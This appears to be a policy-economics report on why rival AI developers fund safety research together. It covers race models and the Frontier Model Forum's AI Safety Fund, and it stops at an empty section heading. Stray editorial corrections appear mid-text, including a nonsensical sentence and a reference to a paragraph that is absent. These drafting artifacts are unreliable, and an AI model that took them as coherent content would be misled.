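# Safety Collaboration Between Rival AI Developers, Tested Against the Economics of Cooperative Research

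## What economists say about rivals who share research

Companies that compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and to sell it to the same customers, also cooperate on making it safe. Several frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their day, have paid into a joint research fund, tested each other's models, written papers together and shared information about threats. In 2026 some of them began planning a common standards body.

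Economists have studied research sharing between rivals since the 1980s, mostly with industries like semiconductors and computing in mind. They ask when rivals gain from cooperating, when each firm leaves the work to the others, and how large a group of cooperating firms will be.

A firm pays for research to get ahead of its rivals. If it shares the results, a rival can make its own product cheaper or better and keep sales the firm would otherwise have won. But knowledge leaks anyway, because engineers change jobs, scientists publish, and rivals take each other's products apart. Economists call the part of the benefit from a firm's research that reaches its rivals without payment a *spillover*. Where spillovers are large, a firm that works alone can't keep its lead for long and has less reason to do the research at all.

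Computing firms had already organised joint research before economists had a theory of it. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, pointed to Europe's ESPRIT programme, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States and Japan's VLSI programme for chips. In each, companies shared basic research but stayed rivals in the market. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin built a small model in which such deals can increase research spending, even though firms stop duplicating each other's work. Most later work starts from this model.

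### The two-firm model

Two firms sell the same product. If they sell Q units between them, the price is P = a − bQ. Before any research, each firm can make a unit at cost A. Research lowers that cost. If firm 1 does an amount x₁ of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost becomes

A − x₁ − βx₂

and firm 2's is the mirror image. The number β is the *spillover rate*, the share of a firm's research result that also benefits its rival, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). An amount x of research costs γx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before.

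The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards. To solve the model one works backwards, starting with output. Suppose each firm picks the quantity that is best for it given the other's quantity, which economists call Cournot competition. Then firm 1 sells

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

and earns b·q₁² minus its research bill of γx₁²/2.

The last term in the bracket is the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1, which has two parts. Each unit of research lowers firm 1's own cost by β, the share of the result that leaks. In this model a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so this adds 2β. The research also lowers firm 2's cost and makes it a more aggressive competitor, which subtracts 1. The net effect is 2β − 1, so a rival's research hurts firm 1 if less than half of the result leaks and helps if more than half does.

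Now go back to the research decision, and suppose that each firm sets its own budget. Firm 1 raises x₁ until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

2(2 − β)[(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 9b = γx₁

The firms are identical, so in equilibrium x₁ and x₂ are the same number x. The bracket then shrinks to (a − A) + (1 + β)x, and solving for x gives research per firm when each decides alone:

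x(alone) = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Suppose instead that the firms form a *research cartel*: they decide together how much research each will do, and go on competing over output. They choose x₁ and x₂ to maximise the sum of their profits. So when they weigh up another unit of firm 1's research, they count its effect on firm 2 as well. The effect on firm 1 carries the weight 2 − β and the effect on firm 2 carries the weight 2β − 1, and these add up to 1 + β. Putting 1 + β in place of the leading 2 − β gives

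x(joint) = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, and these terms are equal when β = ½. When β is lower, each unit of research harms the partner, so firms that decide jointly take that harm into account and do less research than firms that decide alone. They do more when β is above ½, because each unit then helps the partner.

Some numbers make the size of the effect clearer. Take b = 1, γ = 2, a = 15 and A = 6.

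| Spillover rate | Who sets the budgets | Research per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | each firm alone | 2.37 | 7.11 | 9.97 |
| 0.2 | both jointly | 1.43 | 7.86 | 10.71 |
| 0.8 | each firm alone | 1.58 | 7.11 | 13.09 |
| 0.8 | both jointly | 2.81 | 5.63 | 14.06 |

(At β = 0.5 every firm does exactly 2 units, whoever decides.)

The profit column shows that the firms gain from deciding jointly in both cases. They must, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note, because a cartel could always choose the budgets its members would have set alone. At β = 0.2, the firms gain by no longer racing each other, so research falls by about 40 percent and customers pay more. At β = 0.8, they gain by doing research that neither would have paid for alone, and the price drops. Rivals' desire to coordinate their research is therefore not evidence that they will do more of it, since that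 depends on how much of the research leaks between them.

Even the better arrangement falls short of what would be best for firms and customers together. With the same numbers and β = 0.2, the best amount is about 4.2 units per firm, compared with 2.37 when each firm decides alone.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also looked at firms that set both research and output together, as a monopoly would. At high spillovers, the monopoly does more research than a research cartel because it keeps more of the gains, but it sells less than either the cartel or separate firms. At low spillovers, the 1988 article wrongly ranked the monopoly's research above that of separate firms because an inequality was inverted. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected this in a two-page erratum, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. At spillover rates of 0.4 or less, separate firms do at least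 as much research as the monopoly and more than the research cartel. The correction doesn't change the finding that the ranking of the cartel and separate firms reverses at a spillover rate of ½.

The erratum also discusses what determines β in practice. One factor is the kind of research, since generic, early-stage results are harder to keep private than specific development work. Another is the product, since a firm can more easily build a borrowed result into a standardised good. The third is the contract between firms. Members of an agreement learn more from each other than outsiders do, and how much more depends on how they organise it, up to a fully integrated laboratory, where β = 1. β therefore depends partly on the technology and partly on firms' choices.

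### Sharing results and sharing the decision

"Cooperation" between rivals can mean sharing research results or setting research budgets together, and people tend to confuse the two. Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang distinguished them in their 1992 paper *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*. In a *research joint venture*, competing firms share research results, and sometimes costs, while still competing in the product market. They may or may not also set their research budgets together. In a *research cartel*, firms may set budgets together while each keeps its results to itself.

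The table above already contains all four combinations, if one imagines an agreement to share results that raises β from 0.2 to 0.8:

- No cooperation at all: 2.37 units of research per firm.
- Joint budgets without sharing: 1.43.
- Sharing without joint budgets: 1.58.
- Sharing and joint budgets: 2.81.

Sharing research alone or coordinating budgets alone reduces research, but doing both raises it. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) restates the general result that, in an industry that does cost-cutting research, prices are lower and profits higher when all firms share fully and coordinate their investments than when they do only one or neither. The four rows of numbers fit that pattern.

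Sharing research without joint budgets is the easiest arrangement to agree on, because nobody has to show a rival its budget or let a committee set it. But it weakens each firm's incentive to do research. In the formula for firms that decide alone, the payoff to a firm's own research carries the weight 2 − β, which falls from 2 with no leakage to 1 with full leakage. When all of a firm's results go to its competitor, its research lowers its production costs but gives it no lead, and it gets the competitor's results for free. So it cuts back and leaves the research to its competitor. Economists call this *free-riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

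I should not be read as a complaint about shirking, though: see what happens to cost.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

Firms can each do less research without slowing progress. At β = 0.8 each firm does a third less than at β = 0.2, but it gets more of the other's results, so its unit cost is the same. The firms spend less on research and their profits rise from 9.97 to 13.09, but the technology is no further advanced. The outcome is slightly worse with complete sharing (β = 1), where each firm does 1.29 units of research, the cost reduction shrinks from 2.84 to 2.57, and the price rises from 7.11 to 7.29. Kamien, Muller and Zang reached the same conclusion about complete sharing with separate budgets.

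*Dynamic efficiency of Cournot and Bertrand competition with cooperative R&D* (Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove, 2008) sets out two side effects of research that explain why rivals with a joint research budget behave differently from rivals with separate ones. First, some of a firm's research leaks to its competitor and strengthens it, which discourages the firm from doing research. Second, a firm's research raises or lowers the two firms' combined profits, depending on how much leaks. Firms with separate budgets respond only to the first effect, while firms with a joint budget respond to both.

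Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, had found something similar for patents. If firms let each other use their inventions royalty-free, the equilibrium level of innovation effort falls, however many firms take part. Sharing costs has the opposite effect, since a firm will do more research if its partners pay part of the bill. According to the reading notes *Katz (1986)* (2010), cost sharing can raise research above the level without an agreement if leakage is unchanged, while extra leakage without cost sharing can push research below that level.

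Real firms usually do both joint and private research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that run both in parallel. In the model, joint research makes up between 20 and 80 percent of all research, with a larger share where spillovers are higher. This range is very wide and comes from one model, so it is only a rough yardstick, but a joint programme that takes up a fraction of one percent of its members' research falls far below it.

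### How closely the firms compete

So far the two firms have sold identical products, the least favorable case for cooperation. Katz found that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition in the product market is weak, when results would leak even without an agreement, when extensive sharing is technically feasible, and when the work is basic research rather than development.

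A small change to the two-firm model shows the role of competition. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove use a demand function with a number θ for how alike the two products are, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This changes the crucial term from 2β − 1 to 2β − θ, so joint budgets raise research when β exceeds θ/2. That threshold is ½ for identical products, as before, and 0.2 for products with θ = 0.4. If the products don't compete at all, any leakage is enough, because a partner's success takes nothing away from the other firm.

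The threshold also depends on whether firms compete by setting prices or quantities. If they set prices, it is θ/(2 − θ²). For close substitutes (θ = 0.9), joint budgets then raise research only if the spillover rate is above about 0.76, compared with 0.45 when firms set quantities. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove explain that the threshold is higher with price-setting because a rival whose costs fall will cut its price, the other firm has to follow, and both lose.

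The figure of ½ therefore depends on assuming identical products, linear demand and quantity competition, and there is no reason to expect it in a real industry. The general pattern is more robust. The more directly two firms compete over what the research improves, the more of the research has to leak between them before they will do more of it together than they would apart.

Another assumption in these models is that firms that cooperate on research keep competing in the market, but there is some evidence against it. The economist Michelle Sovinsky studied how a change in antitrust policy aimed at collusion affected whether firms joined research joint ventures. The probability of joining fell by an average of 41 percent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among petroleum refiners. If the ventures had been purely about research,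 the change should have made little difference. The result is consistent with collusion being one of their purposes, though it can't show what any particular venture was for.

### Who joins and who stays out

When an industry has more than two firms, some can cooperate while the rest stay out, so economists ask whether the cooperating group will hold together. The standard test comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), a study of price cartels. A coalition of k firms is *internally stable* if no member would earn more by leaving the other k − 1, and *externally stable* if no outsider would earn more by joining as member k + 1. A stable coalition meets both conditions.

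In the cartel model, members hold back output to raise the price. Outsiders always earn more than members because they sell at the same high price without restricting output. The cartel can still hold together, because a member that leaves lowers the price, and with few enough firms the drop is large enough to matter to that member. But the stable group can be small. In a worked example with simple demand and cost curves, the only stable cartel in any industry of four or more firms has three members.

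Research that benefits the whole industry has the same structure. Suppose N identical firms can each put effort q into such research. Each unit of effort is worth b to every firm, whichever firm makes it (this b is unrelated to the demand curve above). Effort q costs the firm that makes it cq²/2.

An outsider looks only at its own benefit and sets q = b/c. The members of a coalition of k firms maximise their joint payoff, so they count the benefit to all k of them, and each sets q = kb/c. Measure payoffs in units of b²/c, to keep the formulas short. Then:

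- a member gets N − k + k²/2;
- an outsider gets N − k + k² − ½.

Now let one member leave. Its own effort drops from k to 1, and each of the k − 1 remaining members cuts back by 1 because there is one firm fewer to care about. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1) in benefits. It saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. Staying is worthwhile only if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which works out as

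k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

and so k can be at most 3. The size of the industry, N, has dropped out. A coalition of three is the largest that holds whether there are four firms or four hundred. (At exactly three, a member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so even that coalition only just holds.)

With ten firms, much of the potential gain from cooperation is lost. If no firms cooperate, total effort is 10 and each firm gets 9.5. If all ten cooperate, total effort is 100 and each gets 50. But a firm that leaves while the other nine keep cooperating gets 81.5, so the coalition of ten is unstable. The stable coalition has three firms and produces a total effort of 16. Its members get 11.5 each, while the seven firms outside it get 15.5 each.

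This result depends on the assumptions that firms are identical, benefits rise in a straight line, and costs rise ever faster. Different benefit or cost curves would give a different number. I think the most important assumption is about what the other members do after one leaves.

In the example, the remaining firms carry on with a slightly smaller programme. Marini (2009), in *Games of Coalition and Network Formation*, describes a different rule, under which a coalition forms only if every named member signs, and a single refusal splits it into individual firms. Under that rule, each of the ten firms gets 50 by staying and 9.5 by leaving, so it stays. This makes the industry-wide coalition stable in a broad class of games that includes this one. But a firm may not believe the threat to break up, because after one departure the nine remaining firms would get 41.5 each by carrying on and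 9.5 each by giving up. If it expects them to act in their own interest, it will leave.

The results are very different if members can keep the benefits to themselves. Bloch's *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (1995) studies associations, such as research joint ventures and groups of firms that adopt a common standard, whose members cooperate to lower their costs and then compete in the market. In the model, each additional member lowers every member's unit cost by the same amount. Outsiders get no reduction and are worse off because their competitors now have lower costs.

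The rules for forming a group matter here. In Bloch's (1996) *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, one firm proposes an association, which forms only if every invited firm accepts. After that, it neither admits new members nor loses old ones, and the remaining firms repeat the procedure.

How large will the first association be? Let it have s of the industry's n firms, and let its founders expect the other n − s to form an association of their own. With linear demand, a founder's profit rises and falls with

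(n + 1)s − s² − (n − s)²

which is greatest at s = (3n + 1)/4. So the industry splits into two unequal groups, one with (3n + 1)/4 firms and the other with (n − 1)/4, as Marini reports. With nine firms, that is seven and two. The expression equals 17 for a member of the group of seven, and would equal only 9 if all nine joined together. (The exact formula applies when it gives whole numbers and when the small group can still survive in the market. With only two firms, both join.)

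Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, explains why seven firms would turn away an eighth even though it would lower their costs. The newcomer gains access to the assets of all seven, while each existing member gains access to those of only one more firm. The newcomer's costs therefore fall much further, making it a stronger competitor at the members' expense. Yi also shows that letting the newcomer pay for admission doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because total industry profit may be lower if every firm joins.

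Yi finds that under open membership, where members can't refuse anyone, an outsider always gains by joining a large venture, and the whole industry ends up in it. That result depends on the firms being alike. Belleflamme (1998), in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*, lets firms differ in how much they gain from each additional member. In an example with four firms whose gains are 1, 3, 5 and 6, the last three form a group and the firm with the least to gain stays out, although it is free to join. If the 3 is changed to a 2, no arrangement is stable.

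Most real cooperation benefits outsiders too, though less than members, because part of what members learn gets out. *Stable and efficient coalitional networks* (Caulier, Mauleon and colleagues, 2011) analyzes a case with three firms. Members of a coalition share their research fully and set budgets jointly, and a fraction of each result also reaches firms outside. Two firms that shut out the third completely form a stable pair only if that fraction is below ½. Above ½, exclusion gives the pair too little advantage, and all three firms do better together.

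This looks like the reverse of the public-good example, where benefits that reach everyone kept the coalition small. The results differ because Caulier and colleagues assume that a firm needs its partners' consent to change the coalition. When everything leaks, a small group could still gain by breaking away from an industry-wide coalition and leave the remaining members worse off, and only those members' refusal to consent stops it. A voluntary association that any member can quit lacks this protection against free-riding.

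[Correction: in the paragraph that begins "How much weight can this result bear?", the words "I think it is fair to say" should also be deleted.]

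## Applying the theory to AI safety research

In the models so far, research makes a product cheaper and affects a rival only through the market. Safety research also changes the chance of an accident, which may hurt a firm's own customers, people who never dealt with it, or every company in the industry. Whether the firm wants its rivals to have its results depends largely on who would be hurt.

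### Three kinds of safety work

Some safety research makes a product more valuable to customers, for example by making a chatbot give fewer false answers or follow instructions more reliably. The firm that does the research gains sales, but loses some of them to any rival that picks up the technique. Such techniques spread easily through staff moves and published papers. This work therefore resembles cost-cutting research on nearly identical products, where firms that set their research budgets jointly do more research only if a lot of it leaks to rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that the market rewards safety only if customers can judge how safe a product is, which buyers of AI systems often can't. Customers will notice wrong answers sooner than a rare but disastrous fault, so improving accuracy is probably more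 profitable than preventing disasters.

Other safety work protects people who aren't the developer's customers, such as training a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. The public gets most of the benefit, and the firm gains only to the extent that lawsuits, regulators or a damaged reputation would have made it pay for the harm. Anyone can see that a model refuses a request, but firms have reason to hide how their filters work, since attackers would like to know too. A rival that copies a safeguard takes few customers away, so sharing it costs the firm little. But cooperation doesn't fix the underinvestment, because firms that set budgets jointly count each other's profits and still leave out the harm to outsiders.

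Finally, some work prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry, for instance by bringing harsh regulation on every developer or by causing a catastrophe that none of them escapes. Here a rival gains even if it learns nothing. To see what this changes, take two firms and let V be what each gains from one unit less accident risk at either of them. A unit of research by firm 1 lowers its own risk by one unit and, through leakage, firm 2's risk by β. Each firm therefore gains V(1 + β), whichever of them did the research. With research costs of γx²/2, as before,

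x(alone) = V(1 + β)/γ

x(joint) = 2V(1 + β)/γ

Joint budgets double two firms' safety research at every spillover rate, including zero, so the threshold of ½ disappears. Spillovers also encourage a firm to do more safety research, whereas they discouraged cost-cutting research, because a rival's accident now harms the firm too. With N identical firms, joint budgets multiply the research by N, so five firms with separate budgets each do a fifth of what they would choose together. This assumes that benefits rise linearly and that the research has no commercial value. The shortfall is the public-good problem from the end of the previous section, and again only a small coalition is stable.

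*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers from AI safety research are probably large, because economists find spillovers more often for intangible assets such as algorithms, and that firms therefore supply too little exploratory safety research. This is an inference from other industries, and the paper does not measure spillovers between AI developers.

One piece of research can also serve several of these purposes. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it sell better and may help keep it under control. A firm deciding whether to share such a method has to weigh the commercial loss against the benefit of a safer industry.

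### Models of AI races

The research models treat safety as something a firm buys with money. In a race it also costs time.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the *enmity* between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

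Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and now it wins with more risk. Gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en)

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions.

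More surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

Joint safety research is meant to let teams be safer while giving up less of their score. The model leaves this out, but it is easy to add. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by λ points instead of 1, the same steps (for teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own) give s = µ/(λen). Halving λ doubles the amount of safety teams choose, up to the maximum, even if they remain bitter rivals.

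The weakest assumptions are that the slightest lead guarantees a win and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes both. It makes the outcome partly a matter of luck and varies how decisive a lead is. In its simulation with fairly hostile teams, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a lead is highly decisive. When a lead is less decisive, public knowledge helps, because teams that discover they are far apart in capability stop cutting corners.

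In a variant of the model, the loser's precautions also count towards overall safety, and the teams then free-ride. Giving the loser half the weight halves the precautions each team takes if enmity is total, neither team knows its capability, and both are below full safety. This variant is closer to a world with several powerful systems in use at once. The model's main weakness for this report is that each team chooses once and its skill at safety is fixed, so it cannot respond to a rival's conduct or learn from the rival's research.

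Askell and colleagues use a more general set-up. Two companies each either develop responsibly ("cooperate") or don't. A company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it exploits the other's cooperation and *d* if neither cooperates. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Five changes therefore make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual cooperation (a higher a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher b), a smaller gain from exploiting the other (a lower c), and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates (a lower d). If a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, the company should cooperate only if it thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is above two-thirds. If shared research reduces the loss from cooperating alone, so that b rises to 1, that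 threshold falls to one-half.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that each company understands what the other did. The second assumption looks weaker, since a rival's safety effort is hard to judge from outside.

Newer work models the race over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They race when that risk is low, but when it is high they can restrain themselves without government involvement, because each fears the disaster and can see what the other does. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival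 responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues on openness, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to a rival's move.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming research to AI that outperforms top human experts. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. The difference is mainly due to the commercial prize for arriving early. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. In the cost-cutting model, the same loss of incentive made full sharing unattractive, but here it lowers the risk because slower capability research gives safety research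 time to catch up.

The number and similarity of firms also affect safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend less of it on safety and more on speed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms with similar technology are more likely to release products too early, although some may instead wait and learn from a rival's experience.

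Most of these models don't let firms choose how much safety research to do together. Fudenberg and Koh fix the rate of safety progress, Gan fixes safety effort, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a two-player race model, takes the rate of safety learning as given. The older economics remains the better guide to the decision to pool research.

### Could sharing safety research backfire?

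Safety research may also speed up capability development. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models a broker that helps developers share computing power, data and designs, and charges a fee that pays for alignment research. This sharing brings deployment closer and raises expected damage. The fee offsets that damage only if the research it funds is sufficiently separate from capability work. If the research contributes too much to capability, more brokering increases the expected damage. Choosing projects whose results don't closely track general capability reduces this problem. Competition may lead firms to choose such projects anyway, since they have most to lose by sharing methods that also improve a rival's product.

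The other worry is that developers will use better safety methods as a reason to go faster. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs didn't speed up. But they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. The worry is therefore justified in this model, though the speedup cancels only 26 to 34 percent of the gain across the improvements Gan tries.

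Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint over racing. A firm that keeps pace with safety can then grow more quickly, so it gives up less by waiting. But racing remains possible even when safety progress is almost as fast as development can go.

Sharing a warning can also reveal how far ahead a developer is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Such a warning helps defenders but may also persuade a rival to speed up. In Ding's model, advanced labs withhold warnings more often because they have more to lose. If the only reward for warning is a lower chance of a shared accident, a lab warns only when the help to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster rival, so voluntary warnings reduce risk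 overall. With a subsidy or other outside reward, a lab may issue warnings that increase overall risk.

### Four predictions and a rival explanation

The *spillover prediction* is that joint decisions on research raise effort when results leak heavily to rivals and lower it when firms can keep results private. If developers began setting budgets together for easily copied work and their total spending on it rose, including private spending, that would support the prediction. Flat or falling spending would count against it, and so would a rise in spending after firms coordinated on work they could keep secret. Arrangements in which each firm sets its own contribution can't test the prediction. Work to prevent industry-wide accidents can test only part of it, because joint budgets should raise effort on that work whether or not results leak.

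The *free-riding prediction* is that contributions stay small where firms share results but set budgets separately. The strongest evidence for it would be a firm cutting its contribution when others raise theirs. Large voluntary contributions would count against it, as would firms matching each other's increases. Small contributions alone are weak evidence. In the example above, five free-riding firms still do a fifth of the work they would do together, so contributions close to zero suggest that the firms also place little value on the work.

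The *rivalry prediction* is that firms cooperate most on work far from the products they compete to sell. If it is right, AI developers will be more willing to share findings about bioweapons or hacking than methods for making a model more accurate. It would count against the prediction if developers regularly exchanged methods that improve their products. It would also count against it if they refused to share work that has no commercial value, unless they had another reason for secrecy, such as keeping information from attackers.

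The *membership prediction* is that coalitions whose benefits reach everyone should stay small, while clubs that keep benefits for members should grow larger but stop short of the whole industry. The relevant size is the number of firms that bear a real cost, because a long membership list proves little if most members pay nothing. It would count against the prediction if most of the industry paid substantially for research that anyone could use, or if a closed club took in every developer. The exact figure of three from the earlier example depends too heavily on that example's assumptions to serve as a test.

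The *signalling explanation* is that firms cooperate mainly to influence regulators, customers and the public. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt government rules. If influence is the main motive, firms should announce joint work mostly around the time laws are proposed, publicize it heavily relative to what they spend on it, and do less of it when political attention fades. Costly work that continues without publicity would be evidence against this explanation. So would publishing results that embarrass the participating firms, though a firm might accept some embarrassment to look credible.

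Signalling and free-riding both predict small budgets. Timing and publicity help distinguish them, because a firm that free-rides has no reason to time its payment to a parliamentary debate. Signalling and rivalry both predict work on alarming dangers that has little to do with the members' products. They differ on dull technical problems that are far from the market and invisible to the public, where rivalry theory predicts cooperation and signalling doesn't. Membership can be ambiguous too, since a small group may consist of the firms with the most to gain from the research or of those that regulators watch most closely.

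A firm can want both safer systems and a better reputation. Evidence that a firm is signalling doesn't show that its work is useless, particularly if outsiders can check that work.

### Estimating how much leaks

Nobody can observe β directly, because no company's accounts record how much its research helped a rival.

One possible stand-in is the time before rivals use the same technique. Another is how much of its work a firm publishes, and how soon. Gan identifies delay and secrecy as reasons why real openness falls short of the ideal, because a late release gives the publisher a head start and private research restores the incentive to race. Staff moves between developers are a third indicator. What a rival needs to use a result also matters, since a paper may be enough to copy an idea but not a method that depends on private data or access to a model's internals.

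All of these measures can mislead. Rivals may discover a technique independently, which makes leakage look higher than it is. A developer may publish only work of little commercial value, so a high publication rate may reflect weak rivalry and be poor evidence of how hard secrets are to keep. Cooperation itself also increases leakage. One therefore needs the leakage rate under the agreement to predict whether joint budgets will raise effort, and also the rate before it to judge what the agreement changed.

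These indicators can rank kinds of work by how easily their results leak to rivals. Except in extreme cases, they can't show whether the spillover rate is above or below a threshold such as ½, and that threshold depends on how closely the firms compete.

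## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI put money into a common fund for safety research through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit they had founded that July. In their joint announcement, which Google published on its blog as *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies offered membership to any organisation that builds and deploys frontier models, shows a strong commitment to safety and is willing to contribute to joint work.

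The FMF has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on severe dangers to the public, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The research fund falls under the second mandate. Under the third, member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats.

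Industry funds the FMF, and its budget is small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025, with no breakdown by company. Programmes accounted for 55 to 61 percent of spending in those years, and administration for most of the rest. The programmes consist mostly of expert meetings and documents, such as a scheme for classifying biological safety tests and a report on how to assess a model's dangerous capabilities.

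### Two rounds of grants

The AI Safety Fund (AISF) dates from October 2023, shortly before governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. It funds independent research, mainly on testing frontier models. The FMF puts its size at $12 million. The donors were the four founding companies, three philanthropies (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

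The FMF has not published how much of the money came from the companies and how much from the philanthropic donors. The companies must have given less than $3 million each on average, because that amount would have covered the whole fund without the donors.

The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. It began the first round in April 2024 with researchers it had approached directly, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI models. The fund would pay only for research on deployed models, and Meridian promised to make the results public.

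For the second round, Meridian invited proposals from anyone working on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents or synthetic content. An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page shows that the last call closed in January 2025. In June Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. In November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, about ten months after the call closed. The change of management may explain part of the wait, but ten months is a long time for research on deployed models, which developers may have replaced before the work starts.

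There is no sign of a third round. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed two rounds and the original donors, with no new money. The FMF plans to spend what is left on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million. The remainder may be under $2 million, since the FMF's executive director puts the total already allocated at more than $10 million.

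### What the grants paid for

The two best-documented results are tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse biology. The biosecurity group SecureBio built one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 expert-checked questions about solving practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. The test measures whether a model can help when laboratory work goes wrong, rather than whether it knows textbook material. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use it.

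The research firm Nemesys Insights wrote the other test, a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* explains that the set follows the stages of a biological threat, so that a developer can find the stages where its model would do the most harm and strengthen its safeguards there. When the FMF issued its annual report, reviewers were still considering whether publishing the prompts would be dangerous.

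The FMF also supports research outside the two rounds. In June 2025 it announced that it and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, were funding a laboratory trial. One group of novices attempts a biological procedure with help from a leading AI model, while a control group has only the internet. The trial measures danger more directly than a question set does, because novices may not be able to carry out the steps in a good answer.

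Rivals have good reason to fund a benchmark together. A benchmark is a standard test that can be run on any model, so once it is built, another developer can use it at almost no extra cost. If the four founders each built their own, they would pay four times for much the same test, and nobody could compare the scores. The average grant in the first round was about $330,000. If the virology test cost that much, a quarter of it was about $83,000, a trivial sum for any of the founders.

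### The fund's size

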